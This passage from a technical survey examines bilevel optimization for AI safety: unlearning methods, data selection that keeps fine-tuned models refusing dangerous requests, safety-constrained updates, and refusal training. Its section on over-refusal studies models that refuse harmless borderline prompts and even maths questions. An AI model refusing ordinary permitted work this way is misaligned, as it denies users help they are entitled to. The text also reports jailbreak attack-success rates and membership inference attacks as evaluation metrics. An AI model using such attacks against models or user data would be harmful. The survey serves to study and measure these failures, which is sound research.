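The extra term R̂ discourages changes so large that the approximation fails. In the two-point example, the output gradient on the retained point is (1, 0), so Δ can change only b. With the squared norm as R and no extra term, minimizing 1 + (3 + Δ₂)² gives Δ₂ = −3 and the weights (1, 0). This calculation doesn't use the forget set, so a developer who had already deleted it could still run the method, as long as they had the retained data and the original weights.

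In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar projection for language models, but with the gradients of the retain loss. They remove from each forgetting update the part that would change the retain loss to first order. Adding the projection to SimNPO raised utility on TOFU by up to 8%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy by only another 0.36%, without reducing MMLU accuracy. If the model fit the retain data exactly, the retain-loss gradients would all be zero and this projection would protect nothing, but the output gradients could still be used to identify harmful changes.

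Output gradients take a lot of computation and memory for language models, however, because a model has a separate score for each possible next token. TOFU's largest task leaves 3,600 answers to retain. If these average 50 tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries, preserving every score imposes about six billion conditions on a model with perhaps seven billion weights. Many conditions may overlap, but no computer could store the gradients of all these scores at once.

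### The MinNorm-OG algorithm

Block and colleagues avoid that cost by working with small batches. Their algorithm, MinNorm-OG, uses the squared norm ‖θ‖² for R and λ‖Δ‖² for R̂, where λ ≥ 0. It alternates between two steps:

1. Choose a batch of retained examples and solve the problem above for that batch, starting from the current weights.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the retain loss.

To solve the first step, we can split the weight vector θ into a part within the span of the batch's output gradients and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The best Δ leaves the first part unchanged and shrinks the remainder by a fraction 1/(1 + λ). The method therefore resembles weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, except that it doesn't shrink them along the directions the current batch's outputs depend on. In the two-point example, b drops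 from 3 to 0 at once if λ = 0 and halves each time if λ = 1.

Small batches introduce a new problem, because the first step also shrinks directions that only other retained examples need. Add a third weight c to the example, along with a retained point that requires c = 2, and let the batches alternate between the two retained points. Whenever c's own point is absent, c shrinks. When the point returns, the second step repairs some of the damage. With a step size of 0.1 for the repair, c settles at the following values after each repair:

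| λ | Shrinkage per step | Final value of c (correct value 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.43 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.92 |

The forgotten weight b goes to zero in every case, since no retained point restores it. But at λ = 99, b takes about 300 steps to fall from 3 to 0.15. A developer using small batches therefore has to choose between fast forgetting and a good fit, although the bilevel problem involves no such choice.

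### What the theory guarantees

For linear models, Block and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem gives exactly the bilevel solution, for any complexity measure and without R̂. This holds because the approximation above is exact when the output is linear in the weights, so weight changes preserve the fit if and only if they are perpendicular to the retained output gradients.

This argument fails even for linear networks, which multiply several layers of weights without any nonlinearity in between. Suppose the output is u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), with u = 1 and v = (1, 3). This network computes the same function as the model (1, 3), and the retained input is again (1, 0) with label 1. The output's gradient at that input with respect to (u, v₁, v₂) is (1, 1, 0), so the relaxed constraint allows u to increase by 1 if v₁ decreases by 1, which makes v₁ 0. The constraint doesn't restrict v₂, so v₂ can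 also become 0. The network then outputs 0 everywhere, which is the simplest possible function but is wrong on the retained point.

The theorem for linear networks therefore includes a suitable R̂ and measures complexity by the norm of the overall linear map instead of that of the individual weights. With this R̂, the relaxed problem again has an exact solution. In the example, forbidding changes to u is enough. The constraint then keeps v₁ at 1, and minimizing the norm sets v₂ to 0.

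For two-layer perceptrons, which have one nonlinear hidden layer, complexity is the number of hidden neurons in use. The guarantee is only approximate. With a specific R̂, the solution still fits the retained data and uses no more neurons than there are retained examples. This is possible because, with the first layer fixed, the output is linear in the second layer's weights, and each retained example gives one equation. If a system of 50 linear equations has a solution, it has one with at most 50 nonzero unknowns, so with 50 retained examples, a network with 1,000 neurons could switch off at least 950.

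This is a weak guarantee for unlearning. It doesn't apply if the network has fewer neurons than retained examples, as most networks do. And if the first layer stays fixed, the remaining neurons keep weights that were learned partly from the forget set.

None of these theorems covers MinNorm-OG as it would run on a neural network. It measures complexity by the norm of all the weights, penalizes the squared norm of Δ, and uses one batch at a time. The theorem for linear models does cover its first step when λ = 0 and the batch is the whole retain set.

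### Three experiments

Block and colleagues tested MinNorm-OG on tasks where forgetting should visibly change what the model does. In the first task, data poisoning, a small network learned to fit points on the curve sin(x) together with some false points, which formed the forget set. They compared the fitted curves after 100 epochs of unlearning with the curve of a retrained network. One baseline was gradient descent on the retain set, which by the theorem has no error to correct once the network fits every point. Another, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

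The second task was label erasure, in which the model must lose its knowledge of a class. The later version of this experiment used coloured versions of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

In the third task, representation collapse, successful unlearning makes the model worse. Colour predicted the correct label in all the retained images, and the forgotten images had kept the model from relying on it. A model trained on the retained images alone would learn the colour shortcut, so a good unlearning method should produce a model that uses it too. An update that only lowers performance on the forget set would not necessarily produce such a model.

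In the reported experiments, MinNorm-OG outperformed the existing methods. For the image tasks, these included NPO; SalUn, which restricts the update to the weights that matter most for the forget set; NegGrad+, which combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set; and SCRUB, which keeps the model close to the original on retained data and pushes it away on forgotten data. Two of the tasks suit the method's definition well. The smooth curve and the colour shortcut are both simple explanations of the retained data, so a preference for simple models should help.

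An outside test was less favourable. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, had an image classifier forget randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. To measure a per-sample gap, they repeated the unlearning and the retraining many times and compared the two distributions of the model's score on each image. The gap is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. They also ran a membership inference attack designed for unlearned models, for which random guessing would be right half the time.

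| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy, forget set | Accuracy, retain set | Per-sample gap | Attack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | 93.8% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 0.06 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 89.0% | 92.3% | 95.8% | 0.34 | 70.0% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 88.2% | 91.9% | 95.8% | 0.34 | 70.0% |
| SCRUB | 90.3% | 94.1% | 95.7% | 0.36 | 68.7% |
| MinNorm-OG | 88.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.64 | 81.8% |
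| SalUn | 92.4% | 95.3% | 98.6% | 0.90 | 92.4% |
| SALA | 94.4% | 95.6% | 100.0% | 0.14 | 52.2% |

The retrained model fits all its training images, which is the setting MinNorm-OG was designed for. Yet MinNorm-OG's accuracy was the same on the forgotten and retained images, which looks like general damage instead of selective forgetting. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set, which the theorem suggests should do nothing, came closer to the retrained model on the per-sample gap. MinNorm-OG took 60 seconds, compared with 242 for fine-tuning and 1,626 for retraining. Xiao and colleagues tuned the baselines by hand, so better settings may exist, but MinNorm-OG's advantage doesn't seem to carry over to forgetting random examples.

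SALA, the paper's own method, selects among the minimizers by behaviour instead of complexity. It estimates how a model typically scores each image when that image is in the training data and when it isn't, then trains the unlearned model towards the appropriate score. On CIFAR-10, these estimates required 64 reference models. Another version gets them from a single training run, but its per-sample gap was 0.25.

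### The simplest model and the retrained model

A developer who wants the simplest model must choose a measure of simplicity, and the choice affects the model's predictions. Suppose a linear model must fit one retained input, (2, 1), with label 2. Minimizing the squared norm gives the weights (0.8, 0.4), while minimizing the sum of absolute values gives (1, 0). On the input (0, 1), these models output 0.4 and 0. Networks that behave identically can also have different norms. A network with weights u and v and output uv outputs 4 both when u = 4 and v = 1 and when u = v = 2, but its squared norm is 17 in the first case and 8 in the second.

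The retrained model also depends on where training starts, so it may not be the simplest by any of these measures. If training in the two-point example starts from (0.2, 0.5), fitting the retained point gives (1, 0.5), while the minimum-norm solution is still (1, 0). The difference matters for a fine-tuned language model, whose starting weights contain nearly all of its knowledge. Shrinking the weights towards zero could erase any knowledge that isn't needed to fit the retain set.

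Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, address this by measuring simplicity as distance from the weights before fine-tuning. Their method, SHIFT, first moves the model part of the way back towards those weights and then trains briefly on the retain set. In the example, moving (1, 3) halfway back to (0.2, 0.5) gives (0.6, 1.75), and fitting the retained point again gives (1, 1.75). This is halfway from (1, 3) to the retrained model, (1, 0.5), so doubling the change recovers it. Luong and Chen prove that this works for any model that is linear in its weights, if the training on the retain set runs to convergence. Under these conditions, the retrained model is the only one that fits the retained data and that the procedure leaves unchanged.

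Real fine-tuning is not linear, so SHIFT uses the doubled change only to predict a retrained model's outputs on the forget set, then trains the actual model towards those predictions. It repeats this process four times. Across nine TOFU settings, its scores on four measures of forgetting differed from the retrained model's by 0.019 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next closest method, NPO, differed by 0.071, though the baselines ran with default settings and a single seed. When training continued for twice as long, SHIFT stayed near the retrained model, while NPO went past it.

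SHIFT was less successful on MUSE's news articles. Verbatim memorization fell to 23.5, close to the retrained model's 20.2, but knowledge of the forget set fell only from 64.4 to 57.2, compared with 32.8 for the retrained model. An ablation on TOFU also raises doubts about whether the theory explains the results. In the proof, the repair step distinguishes retained from forgotten knowledge, but removing it only changed the distance from the retrained model from 0.016 to 0.015. At twice the learning rate, however, removing it nearly doubled the distance.

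SHIFT also requires a copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted material. Such a copy is available for TOFU's fictitious authors but may not exist for hazardous knowledge learned during pretraining.

### Models that don't fit exactly

As the section on OFMU noted, language models don't fit their pretraining data exactly. Some image classifiers don't either. The ImageNet model that Xiao and colleagues retrained classified only 89% of its retained images correctly. In such cases the original model may not minimize the retain loss, and the theorem about vanishing gradients doesn't apply. MinNorm-OG can still run, but its projection then preserves the model's errors on the retained data along with its correct answers.

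Even a model that gets every training example right may not interpolate in the required sense, because the usual loss for classification and text never reaches zero at finite weights. If each input has one correct answer and the model can learn them all, argmin r is empty, as is the argmin of BLUR's lower level with NPO. There is then no simplest minimizer.

Adding a regularization term, as *Loss is Not Behavior* does, also gives this problem a solution. For a single weight θ with loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) and an added term (λ/2)θ², the minimum is at θ ≈ 3.4 when λ = 0.01, where the correct answer has a probability of about 0.97, and at θ ≈ 5.2 when λ = 0.001. The solution goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, so the regularization strength helps define the unlearned model here.

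## SEAL: choosing fine-tuning data that preserves refusals

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can unintentionally make it answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SEAL* that a few harmful examples can cause this, and so can data that look harmless. Their method, also called SEAL, ranks the fine-tuning examples and drops the lowest-ranked ones before training. They designed it for companies that fine-tune their models on customers' data, and for developers whose datasets are too large to check by hand.

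SEAL uses the general form of the bilevel problem, in which the upper level chooses a weight for each example and the lower level trains the model on the weighted data. If the model can fit all its fine-tuning data, the lower-level problem has the same solutions for every set of positive weights. Any useful ranking of the examples then has to come from where training starts and how it proceeds.

### The problem and its penalty form

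Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the text loss on fine-tuning example i, wᵢ for that example's data weight, and s(θ) for the average text loss on a trusted set of safe examples. SEAL's problem is

minimize s(θ) over w, where θ minimizes w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + w_Nℓ_N(θ)

Each example has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into data weights, which are therefore always positive and have a fixed sum.

Computing the hypergradient would require second derivatives, so Shen and colleagues turn the lower level into a penalty. They minimize over w and θ together:

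(1 − γ) s(θ) + γ [Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ) − min Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ′)]

The minimum is over all models θ′, so the bracket measures how much worse θ fits the weighted data than the best model does. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and grows during training, which enforces the lower level more strictly. Because θ also minimizes the safety loss, this is the optimistic formulation, which selects the safest of the models that fit the weighted data equally well.

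The algorithm trains two models. One, θ, learns from both the safe data and the weighted fine-tuning data. The other, θ̂, learns only from the weighted data and provides an estimate of the minimum. The score of example i then changes according to the gap

ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ̂)

A large positive gap means that fitting the safe data has made the example harder to fit, so its score falls. A negative gap raises the score. Since the data weights have a fixed sum, an example effectively loses rank when its gap is above average.

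A small example, which isn't from the paper, illustrates the rule. Three model weights, a, b and c, start at 0. The safety loss is (b + c)², which is zero at the start, as it would be for a model that is already safe. A doubtful fine-tuning example has loss (b − 1)², and a harmless one has loss (a − 1)². Both examples have data weight 1, γ is 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. After ten steps, the gap is 0.24 for the doubtful example and 0.11 for the harmless one, so the doubtful example drops in the ranking.

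The harmless example shouldn't have a gap, since it doesn't affect safety. It has one because the published update multiplies θ's steps on the fine-tuning data by γ but doesn't do the same to θ̂'s, so θ learns everything more slowly. This can reverse the ranking. A harmless example with loss (a − 2)², which starts further from its target, has a gap of 0.44 and ranks below the doubtful one. If both models took steps of the same size, the harmless examples' gaps would be zero and the doubtful example's would be 0.13.

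Training a second language model takes a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues also give a variant without θ̂. It assumes that a large enough model can fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly, which makes the minimum fine-tuning loss about zero for any data weights. The score then depends only on ℓᵢ(θ). An example with an above-average loss drops in the ranking whether it conflicts with the safe data or is hard to predict. The experiments used this variant by default.

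### Results in 2024

For the main experiments, Shen and colleagues built a dataset called RedOrca, which combined 90,000 instructions and answers from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. SEAL kept the highest-ranked 80% of RedOrca, so a perfect ranking would have removed every unsafe example.

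GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the same model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH), from SlimOrca, and from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions in 11 categories. The comparison methods include DSIR, which selects examples whose word patterns resemble those of the safe set, and SafeInstr, which adds a small number of safety instructions to the training data.

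| Method | Llama 3 8B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Merlinite 7B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SEAL + SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

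SEAL improved safety on both models without reducing win rates on SlimOrca. But the safe set came from the same source as the ordinary part of RedOrca, so a selector could have done well by recognizing SlimOrca's style rather than harmful content. DSIR's weaker safety results suggest that word patterns alone weren't enough. Win rates don't measure how many harmful requests the models still answered.

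Most of SEAL's advantage disappeared when the fine-tuning data was harmless. On Llama 2 7B, the win rates for SEAL and random selection were 52.0 and 50.2 on HH, 49.8 and 48.8 on SlimOrca, and 52.6 and 53.5 on HEx-PHI.

Another comparison suggests that the amount of training matters as much as the ranking. Shen and colleagues trained selectors with two smaller models, Pythia and Phi-3, and used the resulting rankings to choose data for fine-tuning Merlinite. When they kept 80% of the data, the average safety win rate rose by 15.7 points with Pythia's ranking, 19.1 with Phi-3's and only 5.0 with random selection. When they kept 20%, the gains were 14.5, 14.2 and 15.2 points, respectively. A short run on random data thus preserved safety as well as a short run on selected data, and it avoided 14 to 20 hours of selector training, about as long as fine-tuning on the whole dataset took.

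Later work has used SEAL mainly as a baseline. *DataShield* (2026) removed the lowest-ranked fifth of examples from the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. In one test, filtering by SEAL's ranking reduced the success rate of harmful requests on HEx-PHI from 76% to 48%, but methods that examine the model's internal representations did better overall. Li, Liu and colleagues object to dropping whole examples in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), because the same answer can contain useful and harmful tokens. Their method ignores tokens that a deliberately unsafe model predicts much better than a model trained for the task does.

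### Why the data weights can stop mattering

Suppose some model fits every fine-tuning example exactly, so the minimum of the weighted loss is zero. SEAL's data weights come from a softmax, so they are all positive, and a model reaches that minimum only if its loss is zero on every example. This is true however small some of the weights are. All of SEAL's possible data weights therefore have the same lower-level solutions, and so the same safety loss in the optimistic problem.

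In the small example, every model with b = 1 fits the doubtful example. The optimistic choice is c = −1, which makes the safety loss (b + c)² zero for any positive data weight. But gradient descent on the fine-tuning data never moves c, because the fine-tuning losses don't contain it. Training ends at b = 1 and c = 0, with a safety loss of 1. Dropping the doubtful example leaves b and c at 0, so the safety loss stays at 0. The optimistic formulation therefore gives no reason to drop an example that raises the safety loss in ordinary training. The pessimistic formulation doesn't either, because c can take any value and the worst safety loss is infinite with or without the example.

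As SEAL's joint training approaches the optimistic solution, its signal fades. With the settings above, the doubtful example's gap falls from 0.24 after ten steps to 0.0002 after a hundred, so the example's score drops early in the run and then barely changes. How far the score drops depends on the step sizes and the starting point, neither of which is part of the bilevel problem.

Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the degeneracy precise with a theorem in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, although they present the theorem as a reason to use a different algorithm. They treat each fine-tuning example as a separate objective, so a model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model has a lower loss on every example. They prove that, if some model fits all the examples, bilevel data selection has the same solutions as choosing the weakly Pareto optimal model with the lowest validation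 loss (here, the safety loss).

The proof shows that both problems allow exactly the models that fit at least one example. A model with a positive loss on every example isn't weakly Pareto optimal, because the model that fits them all has a lower loss on each one. If a model has zero loss on some example, no other model can do better on that example, so the model is weakly Pareto optimal. It is also a lower-level solution when that example gets all the data weight. The data weights can be exactly zero here, and the lower-level solutions depend only on which weights are zero.

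The bilevel problem does not reward keeping more data. In a dataset of 112,000 examples, a solution could put all the weight on a single harmless example and ignore the rest, as long as a model with the lowest possible safety loss can fit that example. SEAL keeps 80% of the data because of a separate decision.

Xiao, Xuan and colleagues also prove that every solution puts all its weight on "useful" examples, meaning those that some model with the lowest validation loss can fit. The doubtful example is useful by this definition, because the model with b = 1 and c = −1 fits it and has a safety loss of zero. They assume that no model minimizes both the validation loss and the loss on the full fine-tuning set. This assumption fails when a model is large enough to fit both datasets, and then every example counts as useful.

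When a conflict between the fine-tuning data and safety is unavoidable, the problem is unstable. If the safety loss is b² instead, no choice of c can compensate for b = 1. The safety loss is then 1 for any positive data weight and 0 when the weight is exactly zero. Softmax weights can approach zero but never reach it, so SEAL's selector can't bring the safety loss to 0. Deleting the lowest-ranked examples before the final training run sets their weights to exactly zero.

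SEAL's memory-saving variant relies on the assumption that causes this degeneracy. The data weights wouldn't matter if a model could fit all the data exactly, but if it can't, leaving out θ̂ biases the ranking against difficult examples. The second case is closer to practice. Shen and colleagues justify assuming near-zero loss on the grounds that models have far more trainable weights than examples, as in full fine-tuning, but they trained the Llama and Merlinite models with LoRA. In a similar LoRA experiment by Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, the loss on the selected RedOrca data was still 1.25 after bilevel selection. If that is an average over tokens, the typical probability of a correct token was about 0.29.

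### Concentration and regularization

For a fixed model, the memory-saving objective is linear in the data weights, so minimizing it puts all the weight on the example with the lowest loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found a milder concentration of weight in SEAL's setting. With Llama 3.1, the top 5% of examples held 42% of the total weight and the top 20% held 64%. Most of the others had weights so close to zero that their order meant little, which is a problem because SEAL keeps the top 80%.

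Their method, S-BDS, adds a term that favours spreading the weight evenly, which reduced the top 5%'s share to 13%. However, if a model can fit the safe data and all the candidate data together, every set of data weights has the same value without the new term. The new term alone would then determine the weights and make them all equal, leaving no ranking. S-BDS also keeps SEAL's near-zero-loss approximation.

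In practice it still produced useful rankings. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen, on patients' questions and doctors' answers. On a benchmark of risky patient questions, S-BDS raised the share of safe answers above that of the best competing selection method by 4.6 points on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen. The final training run also used 25,000 safe answers that clinicians had reviewed and 50,000 unscreened ones, with a fixed weight between the safety data and the rest. Raising that weight made the models safer but reduced their medical ability, so the developer still has to choose the trade-off by hand.

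*Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses bilevel selection to find a single safety example that can repair a fine-tuned model. It adds a regularizer to make the problem strongly convex and to favour selecting few examples. A regularizer on the data weights can determine which weights are chosen, but not which of many equally good models training returns.

### Starting points and training paths

One way to settle that is to define the lower-level solution as the result of a particular training run. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) distinguish a cold start, which retrains the model from the same initial weights after every upper-level update, from a warm start, which continues from the current model and takes much less compute. They argue that most practical algorithms find neither optimistic nor pessimistic solutions, and they list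 example weighting among the problems where both levels usually have many solutions.

If the lower-level loss is quadratic, gradient descent from a cold start converges to the minimizer nearest the initial weights. In the small example with safety loss (b + c)², that is b = 1 and c = 0, which gives the realistic safety loss of 1. Training to convergence still makes all positive data weights equivalent, but stopping early does not:

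| Data weight of the doubtful example | Safety loss after 10 steps | Safety loss after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A small data weight protects the model only by slowing its progress toward a bad solution. Similarly, training Merlinite on a random 20% of RedOrca may have preserved safety so well because it involved far fewer training steps.

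Warm starts have a different problem, because the model can retain the effects of data weights that the upper level has since changed. Vicol and colleagues demonstrated this with dataset distillation, where the upper level optimizes a tiny synthetic dataset and the lower level trains a classifier on it. With a single synthetic image for all ten handwritten digits, a warm-started classifier reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 30.7% from cold starts. But a new classifier trained on the final image reached only 12.9%, because the warm-started one had learned from the whole sequence of images produced during training.

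During selector training, SEAL warm-starts the model parameters θ and also trains them directly on the safe data. But the final model starts again from the original aligned model and trains only on the selected examples. SEAL's win rates therefore test whether the selector's ranking still helps when the model is retrained. It largely did, even when the ranking came from a different model.

*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) goes further and uses only the model that a training procedure returns, not the lower-level loss. The method changes one upper-level variable at a time and measures how the returned model changes. This suits problems where the training path matters, but weighting each RedOrca example separately would require about 112,000 training runs for each update of the data weights. The convergence theorem also requires the returned models to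 approach true lower-level minimizers.

Weighting whole data sources instead of single examples leaves far fewer variables to optimize. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In a small test with GPT-2, the method gave almost no weight to a source whose answers the researchers had replaced with full stops. But the theory assumes a strongly convex lower level, which has only one solution, so it doesn't cover problems where several solutions tie and the training path determines which one is reached.

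### ASCENT: constraining the updates

Qi, Wang and colleagues introduced *ASCENT* in October 2026. It keeps all the fine-tuning data but changes what the model learns from them, without solving a bilevel problem. It defines a safety score as the average rating a judge model gives the model's answers to harmful prompts, and estimates how each weight matrix affects this score.

The gradient of the safety score with respect to a weight matrix is also a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits it into rank-one components E₁, E₂, … with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. ASCENT keeps the r strongest components. At regular intervals, it moves the weights along their combined direction, which to a first approximation raises the safety score faster than any other update of the same size and rank. Between these calibrations, it uses the same components to correct the updates from ordinary fine-tuning.

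ASCENT shrinks only the parts of an update that reduce safety. If the update's coefficient along Eᵢ is negative, ASCENT divides it by 1 + λvᵢ², where vᵢ = σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) and λ sets the strength of protection. For example, if σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 3, then v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = 0.6. An update with coefficients −1 and 0.5 would change the safety score by about 4 × (−1) + 3 × 0.5 = −2.5. With λ = 10, the first coefficient shrinks to −0.135 and the second stays at 0.5, so the estimated change becomes +0.96.

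Qi and colleagues prove that this correction is the unique solution of a small optimization problem, which balances closeness to the original update against estimated harm to safety. Each step is therefore much better posed than SEAL's choice of data weights. The components can be less stable, because a small error in the gradient can change them substantially when two strengths are nearly equal. The theorem covers only single steps, so it doesn't determine which model a full run will produce.

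They tested ASCENT on four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and four tasks. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics (GSM8K) and news classification (AG News) are typical. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests in JailbreakBench that the model answered:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Attack success | AG News accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 82.4 | 24.0 | 78.6 | 24.0 |
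| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0 | 29.0 | 94.0 | 39.0 |
| SafeLoRA | 83.4 | 26.5 | 94.2 | 33.5 |
| SaLoRA | 83.2 | 28.0 | 94.4 | 38.0 |
| GuardSpace | 83.6 | 24.5 | 94.2 | 37.0 |
| SPA | 85.2 | 25.0 | 93.6 | 35.5 |
| ASCENT | 86.6 | 9.5 | 95.0 | 2.5 |

Across all 16 combinations of model and task, ASCENT had the best task score and the lowest attack success, between 1.5% and 14.5%. None of the other four methods made a model safer than before fine-tuning. Much of the difference comes from the calibrations, which train the model for safety. On GSM8K, calibration alone reduced Llama's attack success from 29.0% to 19.5%, below the original 24.0%. It also lowered accuracy to 82.6%. Correcting the task updates as well restored accuracy and reduced attack success to 13.0%, and repeating the calibration every 16 steps reduced it further to 9.5%.

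The comparison methods all restrict updates or protect particular weights, so these results don't show how ASCENT compares with SEAL. The four tasks also include no harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so they don't measure over-refusal.

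## Refusal training and over-refusal

SEAL and ASCENT are designed to preserve refusals that a model has already learned. Teaching a model to refuse is also a bilevel problem if the developer wants the most helpful model among those that refuse harmful requests. The lower level minimizes a loss on harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, and the upper level minimizes a loss on harmless prompts, which it should answer. A model that refuses everything does as well on the lower level as one that refuses only harmful prompts, so over-refusal depends on which lower-level solution training selects.

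### An example with two weights

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability σ(b + wx), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Harmful prompts have x = 1. Borderline prompts, which look alarming but are harmless, have x = 0. The weight b is a general tendency to refuse, and w is the model's extra reaction to real harm. The text loss gives

f = log(1 + e^(−(b + w))) for harmful prompts and r = log(1 + e^b) for borderline ones

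Like the NPO loss, f never reaches its lower bound of zero, so the lower level has no minimizer. A tolerance of 0.01 fixes this by accepting any solution with f at most 0.01. This requires b + w to be at least 4.6, which means refusing at least 99% of harmful prompts.

Many models meet this requirement. With b = w = 2.3, the model refuses 91% of borderline prompts, and with b = −5 and w = 9.6 it refuses 0.7%. Gradient descent on f alone, starting from b = w = 0, leads to the first model, because f depends only on b + w, so every step changes both weights equally. The second model is better on the upper-level objective, but the upper-level problem has no minimizer either, since lowering b and raising w always reduces r further.

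Suppose the model's limited ability to recognize harm keeps w from exceeding 6. Then b must be at least −1.4, and even the best model refuses about 20% of borderline prompts. Selection alone can no longer eliminate over-refusal, and reducing it further would mean refusing fewer harmful prompts.

Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 99% to 99.9%, but it also raises b to 0.9 and the refusal rate on borderline prompts to 71%. As the tolerance goes to zero, b goes to infinity and the model refuses everything, so strict priority for refusal is the wrong goal for such a model.

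### Which harmless prompts to train on

Developers usually try to prevent over-refusal by adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied this approach with a weighted sum, α times the loss on harmful prompts plus 1 − α times the loss on harmless ones. To measure over-refusal, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these sanitized prompts before training and 100% after training on harmful prompts alone. With α = 0.2, it still refused 71%.

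They then compared two sets of harmless training data: about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, and 248 examples made from the sanitized prompts.

| Harmless training data | Harmful prompts answered, three tests | Maths questions refused (GSM8K) | Borderline prompts refused (OR-Bench-Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any refusal training | 80–86% | 0% | 17% |
| Alpaca | 0–1% | 96% | 100% |
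| Sanitized prompts | 2–8% | 1% | 59% |

Both trained models refuse nearly all harmful prompts, but one also refuses school mathematics questions. Most of the over-refusal therefore comes from selection, though the small rise in harmful answers suggests that some of it comes from a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

Adding a third weight, u, for alarming wording to the two-weight example shows why general instructions help so little. Harmful prompts now score b + w + u, borderline ones b + u, and ordinary ones b. Suppose training uses only harmful and ordinary prompts and reaches scores of 4.6 and −4.6. The smallest weights that give these scores are b = −4.6 and w = u = 4.6, and gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. Borderline prompts then score 0, so the model refuses half of them. It could learn that alarming wording isn't the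 reason to refuse only from borderline training data. The example doesn't explain why the Alpaca model refused maths questions, which contain neither harm nor alarming words.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Training on these pairs mainly reduced false refusals on similar held-out pairs, while training on a separate set of harmless prompts that look dangerous reduced them on prompts of that kind. Each dataset seems to help mostly with prompts like its own. Models need much less data to learn to refuse harmful prompts. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier experiments, a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

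### Constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that a reward model, fitted to people's preferences, scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) splits those preferences in two. Crowdworkers compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which gives a reward model R and a cost model C. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The intended problem requires C ≤ 0 for every answer, but this is hard to enforce, so the method limits the average instead:

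maximize average R subject to average C ≤ −d

The number d sets how strict the limit is, and an adaptive multiplier λ ≥ 0 enforces the limit, as in PDU. Making the model safer than the limit requires doesn't improve the objective, so safety is a constraint with a tolerance rather than a true priority.

Later versions of the problem, such as the one in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), also subtract β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If we could choose these probabilities freely, the problem would be well-posed. It would be convex, and a model that always refuses would normally meet the limit strictly, so Slater's condition would hold and a finite multiplier would exist. The unique solution would multiply the reference probability of each answer y by a factor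 proportional to

e^((R(y) − λC(y))/β)

Among models that do equally well on the rest of the objective, the KL term therefore favours the one closest to the reference model. The objective is convex in the model's output probabilities but not in the network's weights, which are what training adjusts. It is still a much better starting point than a forget loss with no minimum.

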